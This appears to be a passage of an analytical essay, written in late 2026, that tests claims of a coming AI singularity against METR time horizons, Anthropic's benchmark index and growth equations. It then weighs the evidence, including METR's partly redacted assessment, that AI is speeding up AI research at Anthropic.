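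The forecast of 11,136 hours was also wrong. METR found a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models in November, about a four-hundredth of the forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but its previous change of tasks moved individual horizons by only about half. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would take more than two and a half years to grow from 27 hours to 11,136.

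The doubling time remains somewhat uncertain because the public record is incomplete. Companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and Anthropic's August risk report covered two that it has no plans to make public. METR also doesn't estimate a time horizon for every public model, and its spring list of models without one included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A chart of announcements can therefore show months of internal progress as a sudden leap, or miss a faster trend inside a company.

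"One-time event" may itself be too strong. In November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025 (see *Look for AI speeding up AI research*). That is close to 1.86, the lower of Anthropic's ratios in April, and far from 4.28.

### Why the jump happened

Todd considered several explanations in the spring, before anyone could check them against later models.

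Chance now looks less likely to explain the first high score, because Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stayed above the old line too. The choice of benchmarks could still have exaggerated the jump for all three. Anthropic calls this its greatest uncertainty, and few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model at that level precisely. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, than Epoch's does.

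Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Todd notes that it had been behind on Epoch's index, so a large gain over earlier Claude models could have just brought it level. Outside estimates that converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry-wide trend, but they reuse Anthropic's own data, and such conversions are unreliable.

A larger training run would explain why the level rose once and the slope then returned to normal. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. Zvi also attributes the jump to the model's size. If training compute rose in proportion, Anthropic increased it in one step by about as much as the industry usually does in a year, and it could not repeat that every two months. The evidence on compute is limited. Ryan Greenblatt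 guessed that training took about 10^27 operations, which would be normal for the industry at that date but could still have been a big step for Anthropic.

Better agentic skills are harder to judge as an explanation. A model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes might manage a task of several months almost as well as one of several weeks, in which case horizons should grow faster and faster. Such skills may account for part of the jump in the 80% horizon. But on this explanation growth should keep accelerating, and Anthropic's index showed no further acceleration in June or September.

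The explanation that matters most for a singularity is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it withheld the details, so outsiders cannot check this. Any help from AI must also have come from models older than Mythos Preview, which makes this explanation less likely. Todd estimates that even Mythos Preview would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, while the jump looked like a speed-up by a factor of roughly three.

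The explanation that best fits the later results is a bigger model, with some catching up. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of the model's size from that of the research advance Anthropic kept secret, but either could cause a one-time jump without changing the pace of progress afterwards.

### Cyber scores can double even faster

Scores on cybersecurity tests can rise severalfold from one model release to the next. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives 50 groups of crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working attack. With safeguards off, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, a sevenfold rise, or almost three doublings.

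It is also a rise from three successes to 22. If partial successes count, the scores are 35.2% and 68.8%, so the two models are only about one doubling apart. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, the score rose only from 73.1% to 78.8%.

Percentage scores also can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed 100%. Mythos Preview had already scored 70.8% on the Firefox test, so no later model can double its score. A sevenfold rise from a score near zero may mark an important new ability, but it can't serve as the growth rate for a trend.

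### A checklist for short doubling times

The same questions apply to any doubling time of a few weeks, including one that can be calculated from Todd's essay. Todd writes that in the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. Since 81 is about 2^6.3, that is one doubling roughly every eight weeks.

| Question | Mythos Preview: three weeks | Anthropic's revenue: eight weeks |
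|---|---|---|
| How many models or data points does it rest on? | One model after the breakpoint | One quarter, in which revenue tripled |
| How wide is the interval? | Three to eight weeks, from the uncertainty in one score | Todd gives none |
| Does it survive a different starting point? | No. Moving the breakpoint back one model gives seven weeks | No. From January to August 2025 the doubling time was about 3.5 months |
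| Is the measure near its ceiling? | Yes, for both the index and METR's tasks | Revenue has no fixed ceiling, but a shortage of computing power limits sales |
| Did the developer use much more compute? | Probably, though Anthropic has not published the amount | It needs more to serve more customers, and Todd doubts there is enough |
| Did the next result confirm it? | No. Mythos 5 showed no further acceleration | Todd thought the rate unlikely to last, and named the next three to six months as the test |

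Revenue growth is also slower when measured across two companies instead of one. Todd puts the combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026 at about eightfold a year, which is a doubling every four months. Some of Anthropic's growth came from gaining market share, and that cannot continue once it has most of the market.

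## Test whether the growth leads to a singularity

Growth with a constant doubling time, however short, does not lead to a finite-time singularity, because only a finite number of doublings can happen before any given date. A singularity requires doubling times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

### Add up the doubling times

Say the next doubling takes T months, and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. All the doublings together take

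**S = T + qT + q²T + q³T + …**

Multiplying both sides by q gives the same sum without its first term, so qS = S − T. Solving for S gives the time left until the singularity:

**S = T ÷ (1 − q)**

This works only if q is less than 1. With T at 3.6 months, METR's current estimate:

| q | The next four doublings, in months | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6, 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 | about 7 months |
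| 0.76 | 3.6, 2.7, 2.1, 1.6 | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 3.6, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6 | 36 months |
| 0.99 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.5, 3.5 | 30 years |
| 1 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | no date |

The singularity date is very sensitive to q. Between the rows for q = 0.9 and q = 0.99, the length of the second doubling differs by only ten days, but the date moves by 27 years. METR's estimates of doubling times aren't nearly that precise. The 95% interval for one of its January estimates spanned 54 days.

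METR's published estimates of the doubling time aren't comparable, so a q calculated from them doesn't mean much. The fall from seven months to 3.6 months since March 2025, over about 4.75 doublings, gives a q of about 0.87 and a singularity in early 2029. But the rise since January's shortest estimate gives a q above 1 and no singularity.

Even doubling times that shrink towards zero may not produce a singularity. Suppose the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Starting from 3.6 months, a thousand doublings would take 27 months and a million would take a little over four years. But the total time grows without limit as doublings are added, so the curve never reaches infinity.

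### The growth equation and its blow-up date

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation:

**dA/dt = kA^r**

Here A is the capability of AI and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^r, which gives three cases:

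- If r is below 1, improvement speeds up by less than capability does, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0.5, capability grows roughly as the square of time.
- If r equals 1, both double together. The doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, by the factor q = 2^(1−r). An r of 2 gives a q of 0.5, and an r of 1.15 gives a q of 0.9.

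The date of the singularity follows from a short calculation. Rearrange the equation so that A is on one side and time on the other: A^(−r) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides from the starting capability A₀ gives

**(A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) ÷ (r − 1) = kt**

When r is above 1, A^(1−r) falls towards zero as A grows. So A reaches infinity at the time when that term vanishes:

**t\* = 1 ÷ (k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1))**

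If A₀ = 1, k = 1 per year and r = 2, the singularity comes after one year, and the curve is the same as in the first section, 1 divided by the time left.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, discuss an example with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a q of about 0.76, taken from a working paper on automated AI research. All the doublings together take 19 months. The first nine, which multiply capability by 512, take a little over 17 months, and infinitely many more have to fit into the remaining seven weeks. (Their r is a ratio of research returns to difficulty, though it too has its threshold at 1. Estimates of it come in *Look for AI speeding up AI research*.)

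In this equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result is specific to the equation. He lets the speed of improvement depend on capability in any way, then adds up the time needed for each small gain. If the total time for capability to become infinite is finite, there is a singularity.

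| Speed of improvement is proportional to | How A grows | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | as the square of time | No |
| A | exponentially | No |
| A log A | double-exponentially | No |
| A (log A)² | faster than any 1 ÷ (time left) curve at first, then to infinity | Yes |
| A^1.001 | to infinity | Yes |
| A² | as 1 ÷ (time left) | Yes |

In the A log A row, the exponent grows exponentially, so the second, third and fourth doublings take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord notes that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

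Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence for a singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite on every date.

Growth described as super-exponential is not always faster than exponential. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) applies the term to any curve with a positive third derivative, which means that its acceleration is increasing. An ordinary exponential meets this definition, and so does the cube of time, whose doubling time keeps getting longer. Orban tested his detection method only on simulated data.

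### Each round of improvement takes time

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so each gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, AI improves AI in rounds, and each round includes work such as designing, training and testing a model. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires the time per round to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The gains also have to add up without limit, but this is a much weaker requirement, since adding the same small amount in every round is enough.

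It is easy to confuse generation time with doubling time. Imagine that every round takes six months, and that each new system is so much better at research that the number of doublings per round itself doubles:

| Round | Growth during the round | Number of doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 | 3 months |
| 3 | 16 times | 4 | 1.5 months |
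| 4 | 256 times | 8 | about 3 weeks |

Within two years, the doubling time has fallen from six months to about three weeks, but this is still double-exponential growth. Each row takes six months, so the total time grows without limit as rows are added, even if the doubling time shrinks to minutes. Setting q at 0.5 because the doubling time halves with each row would wrongly predict a singularity 12 months after the start, since q is the ratio between successive doublings, not successive rows.

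Yudkowsky's example of machines that design their own processors does reach a singularity, because each generation is faster and so designs the next in less time. Ord traces a similar model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Fast cycles of improvement, such as scaffold rewrites, affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of gains if the slower parts did not improve too.

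Li and colleagues reach the same result with a different method. They change the growth equation so that a new idea helps research only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the singularity, however strong the feedback is. The proof depends on where the delay enters the equation, and it does not cover a system that also has some instant feedback. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and the feedback in their example, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had grown by ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, would have grown by 20, or about a millionfold, roughly six months later.

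Ord describes one plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Growth starts at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth speeds up. Once generation times can fall no further, growth continues at a faster but steady exponential rate, then eventually levels off. Someone who measured the middle of this process could see doubling times shrink for years and correctly call the growth super-exponential, but would be wrong to extrapolate it to infinity.

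An intelligence explosion could still be harmful, and a technological singularity in Vinge's or Good's sense could still happen, because neither definition requires any quantity to become infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### What an infinite time horizon would mean

A measure can also reach infinity without a technological singularity. Engineers often rate a machine by its average time between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that time is infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%.

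Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves much the same way. An infinite horizon would mean that a model never fails at tasks like those in METR's collection, however long they are. The model could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another model could be far better at harder tasks of the same kind.

The problem is worse for a measure that compares AI with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes judging models against human success rates, which also fall on long tasks, instead of a fixed 50%. It finds more support for a finite-time singularity on that measure than on METR's. But once a model is at least as reliable as people at every task length, its horizon has no finite value. The horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* equals more than 800,000 years of continuous work. According to the reply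 published there, a statistical model that produces such a number has the wrong parameters or is wrong altogether.

A logarithmic scale would still show a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. The Epoch index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so if horizons were approaching a singularity, the index should also head towards infinity, rising far faster than its recent 14 points a year.

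### Singularities that people have fitted to data

The most famous singularity date before Kurzweil's was Friday, 13 November 2026, three weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that the human population would become infinite on that day. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted the growth equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958, and found an r of about 2.

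With r = 2, the doubling time is always half the time left until the predicted singularity. It was about 30 years in 1960, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. It should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's paper gave an error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect the event to happen. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) says that the paper's discussion section anticipates social, biological or ecological limits that would keep the population in check.

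Even so, the equation kept working for decades. In 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday, the population was still above the equation's prediction, although its yearly growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper came out. The population stayed close to the curve for about 30 years after its growth rate stopped rising, because slower growth took that long to erase its lead over the curve. The population now grows by less than 1% a year, so a doubling would take more than 70 years.

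Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart shows the shrinking gaps between milestones in evolution and technology. *The 21st Century Singularity* fits a hyperbola, the type of curve that r = 2 produces, to this data and finds a singularity in 2029 instead of Kurzweil's 2045. Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029, but that is a different event, so neither date confirms the other.

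**METR's time horizons.** In 2025, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted curves that divide a constant by some power of the time left until the singularity. The predicted date was 6 November 2025 with a power of 1, 6 May 2026 with a power of 2, and 15 November 2026 with a power of 3. The author considered powers above 3 implausible. Even the simplest hyperbola seemed to fit three times better than an exponential.

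A reader, gjm, found the reason in the code. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two curves' errors in the horizons. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 200 minutes for a model that manages 100 is as bad as predicting two minutes for a model that manages one. On an ordinary scale, the first error, squared, is 10,000 times larger. A curve fitted to logarithms therefore does poorly on the longest horizons, which affect the comparison most. When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with a power of 2.

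The author checked the code, agreed, and put a correction at the top of the post. All three dates have since passed, and the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours.

Even when the fitting is done correctly, more than one curve can match the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a reanalysis of METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2. It compares growth in ability at a steady rate, at an accelerating rate, along a flexible power curve, and towards a ceiling. All four curves fitted about equally well. The steady curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and the accelerating one in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

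The analyst also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. This kind of analysis starts with a guess about the singularity's date and updates it using the data. Here the guess barely changed, so the data contained almost no information about when a singularity might come, or whether one would.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) fits hyperbolas to five measures at once: scores on MMLU, a knowledge test; the number of tokens a dollar buys; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. The essay is partly a joke and includes a countdown to the millisecond, but its method contains a useful check.

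Pedersen found that the combined fit always improved as he moved the singularity further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fit noisy data well. The resulting date was just the latest one he had let the computer try. He then checked whether each measure had a best date, with worse fits both before and after it. Only the count of papers did, and its best date was a Tuesday in 2034. He later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, but the date did not change because it had never depended on MMLU.

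Pedersen concludes that human attention is accelerating while the machines improve steadily. The claim about attention has better support than the claim about machines. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never follow a hyperbola for long, and the Copilot series has only two data points. Pedersen also took logarithms of tokens per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth.

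### The opposite reading: overlapping S-curves

Everything that grows exponentially in the real world eventually slows down. The simplest equation for this adds a brake to exponential growth:

**dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)**

K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is 1% slower than a pure exponential. When A is 10% of K, growth is 10% slower, which would be hard to detect in doubling times as uncertain as METR's, even though the ceiling is then just over three doublings away. The result is an S-curve. It rises most steeply at its inflection point, where A is half of K, and then flattens.

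In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data might already show such a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the skill of working through a problem in steps before answering. Developers began to train reasoning on a large scale in 2024. The model multiplies the effects of the two curves, so reasoning can keep overall progress going after basic ability stops improving much. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If enough breakthroughs each start a new S-curve as the last one fades, growth looks exponential until the breakthroughs stop.

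Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. This made the S-curve appear to fit far better, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The hyperbola had the same mismatch, as gjm found, so the same flaw made both a singularity and a plateau look better than steady exponential growth.

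The later data are a stronger test. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, so if it was close to the curve, the ceiling should be about four and a half hours at most. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, but the interval ran from under two hours to over 20, so that estimate alone was weak evidence. Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the best public models reached 27 hours in November, about six times that ceiling. Changes to METR's tasks can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

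The model with two S-curves has done little better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. But in November, METR found that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, and the Epoch index had just reached a new record.

The broader idea may still hold, because Ge and colleagues said that another breakthrough could keep growth going. Some support comes from Epoch AI, which found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train reasoning more easily. The speedup could be the steep part of a new S-curve or a lasting change to a faster exponential.

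But a theory that allows any number of future breakthroughs fits almost any record, so only dated forecasts can test it, and the ones from February failed. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, therefore has too strong a title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The original paper presented the slowdown as a plausible alternative and left open the possibility that exponential growth might continue.

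### How early could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues asked how soon an ideal observer could distinguish an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, research produces ideas at random times, and each idea multiplies capability by the same factor. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate under steady growth, but in an explosion each idea makes the next one come sooner.

The observer sees exactly when each idea arrives, and she knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. She decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The figures below use the same feedback as the 19-month example, and growth starts at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

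| Each idea improves capability by | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time then left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

An observer can tell whether growth leads to a singularity with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but only near the end if it comes in a few large jumps. Evidence builds up slowly at first because growth that leads to a singularity starts out the same as growth that doesn't, and each new idea separates them a little more. When the acceleration per idea is small, twice as many ideas give about eight times as much evidence.

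Real observers are much worse off, since they see model releases instead of ideas and have to estimate both the starting rate and the acceleration. METR says its horizon estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two, or one doubling, in each direction. In the 100% row, even the ideal observer needs nine exact doublings, while METR's horizon has doubled fewer than five times since March 2025.

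These results are not forecasts, and nobody knows how large a typical idea is. The table also assumes that the acceleration began with the first idea. An observer who doesn't know when it began, or who tests again after every release, faces a harder problem that the model does not solve. But a company may have internal evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much research its AI systems do.

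Even someone who knew that an explosion was under way would be uncertain about the date of the singularity. If each idea doubles capability, the singularity arrives an average of 19 months after the start, but the middle 90% of outcomes range from about 10 to 32 months. The range narrows in months as the singularity approaches, but it stays just as wide relative to the time left.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion without assuming random ideas. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future curve, so past data can't settle it without strong assumptions about how the curve continues. Strong feedback over some period is evidence for an explosion and weak feedback is evidence against one, but the strength of the feedback could change later. He also recommends tracking generation times and how much further they could fall. He suggests that governments could require the leading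 AI companies to report these times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

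## Look for AI speeding up AI research

A company can keep AI improving at a steady exponential rate by buying more chips and hiring more people each year. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, something has to speed up progress more as AI gets better, and the obvious candidate is AI doing the research. Evidence about whether this is happening matters more to the singularity argument than another chart of steep growth, because AI improving its own research could turn fast exponential growth into an intelligence explosion.

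A trend can bend upward without AI speeding up AI research. The speed-up that Epoch AI found is best fit by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times steeper. A new training method could produce that pattern even if people did all the research.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort (which also includes the computing power used to run experiments), and more effort produces better models. The first link is weak if AI only speeds up work that wasn't slowing research down. The second is weak if researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The third weakens as the easy discoveries run out.

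### What METR found inside Anthropic

The closest outside look at this loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but had free use of Anthropic's models.

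The data included scores for models that Anthropic never released, and the date each became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the same index that produced the three-week doubling time in April. METR compared the index's slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

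| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how much the result depends on choices such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

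In September, Anthropic described the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time event. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone can still be explained by a single jump with no change in slope, but the internal models rule that out. On his account, the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The estimate could also be too high, because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

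Even if the pace did double, the doubling time of a measure like the time horizon would halve only once. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and whether it does depends partly on what caused the doubling.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the 80% figure, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so it still helps mostly by assisting people, though researchers described "signs of life".

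Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined them.

The redactions went much further than that. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions took out "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

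From the evidence that remains public, outsiders can see that an index rose faster, and can argue about the fit. They can't see why METR thinks AI caused most of the rise, which is the part of the finding that the singularity argument needs. The hidden evidence isn't conclusive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy requires the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

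In its filing, Anthropic explained that the decision rested on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of current ones. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. He adds that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when.

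Acting on a forecast makes some sense, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the announcement is a prediction, so people are wrong to cite it as proof that AI has doubled the pace of AI research.

The observed acceleration was already close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in the private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

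### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. This multiplier is called the researcher uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates it at about 10. She took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. Her estimate has four steps.

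| Step | Assumption | What has to rise, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pace of progress has doubled, and AI is the reason | Overall progress: 2 times |
| 2 | Capability is training compute multiplied by software gains, and training compute is growing no faster than before | Pace of software progress: 2 to 3 times |
| 3 | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour has had a boost | Research labour: 4 to 9 times |
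| 4 | Ideas get harder to find, and human staff grow at about the old rate | Research labour today: about 10 times |

The second step relies on the fact that when two quantities multiply, their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add. Suppose software and training compute each used to supply half of progress. For total progress to become twice as fast while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution has to rise from one half to one and a half, so software has to improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI's share of the acceleration is uncertain.

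In the third step, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The fourth step is a rough adjustment. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each later gain takes more work. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace but cannot at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. Cotra judges that after several months, the uplift must be above the 4 to 9 that would have been enough at the start.

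She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that each researcher gets ten days' worth of thinking, reading and typing done every day. This is different from each researcher leading a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result is very sensitive to the first step. If software's share is still half or two-thirds and the fourth step is left out, METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 gives an uplift of about 3. Under the same assumptions, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives an uplift of about 2 to 25.

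Kwa, also of METR, gets a smaller number by starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. This figure barely changes if coding and other work are closer substitutes or closer complements than the formula assumes, but it falls if AI writes longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, and correcting for that lowers the uplift to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

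He also estimated that doubling the overall pace of research and development would take an uplift of about 3.5. That is well below Cotra's 10, mainly because he requires only software research to double, while she also requires it to make up for training compute. Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, so both could be right only if the uplift roughly quadrupled in about half a year, or if AI was already helping a great deal with work other than code.

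### What researchers say about their own speed

Cotra finds it striking that her estimate of 10 matches what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, the average answer from employees was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In a company survey in March, the median answer had been four times.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's experiment with open-source developers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were slower partly because they had little experience with the tools. Anthropic's staff have more experience, and the tools are far better now.

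By February 2026, METR (2026) had found that its follow-up study was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so the speed-up it measured was probably too low. Polls can still have the opposite error and overstate the effect of AI.

Speed is also different from value. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about the two separately because people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If someone sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take, but only two are worth running, setup is ten times faster but research has gained much less.

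In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already called the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. Emoji reactions on Slack are even weaker evidence. The agreement between 10 and 12 is better treated as coincidence than as confirmation.

### More computing power as a rival explanation

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments also use computing power. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for this experiment compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to below half.

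He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and Anthropic also multiplies its research compute by K, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. AI's share is therefore 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

The same point undermines the third step in Cotra's arithmetic. She squares the speed-up because experiment compute had no extra boost. If compute rose in step with labour, an uplift of two to three times would be enough to explain the doubled pace, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

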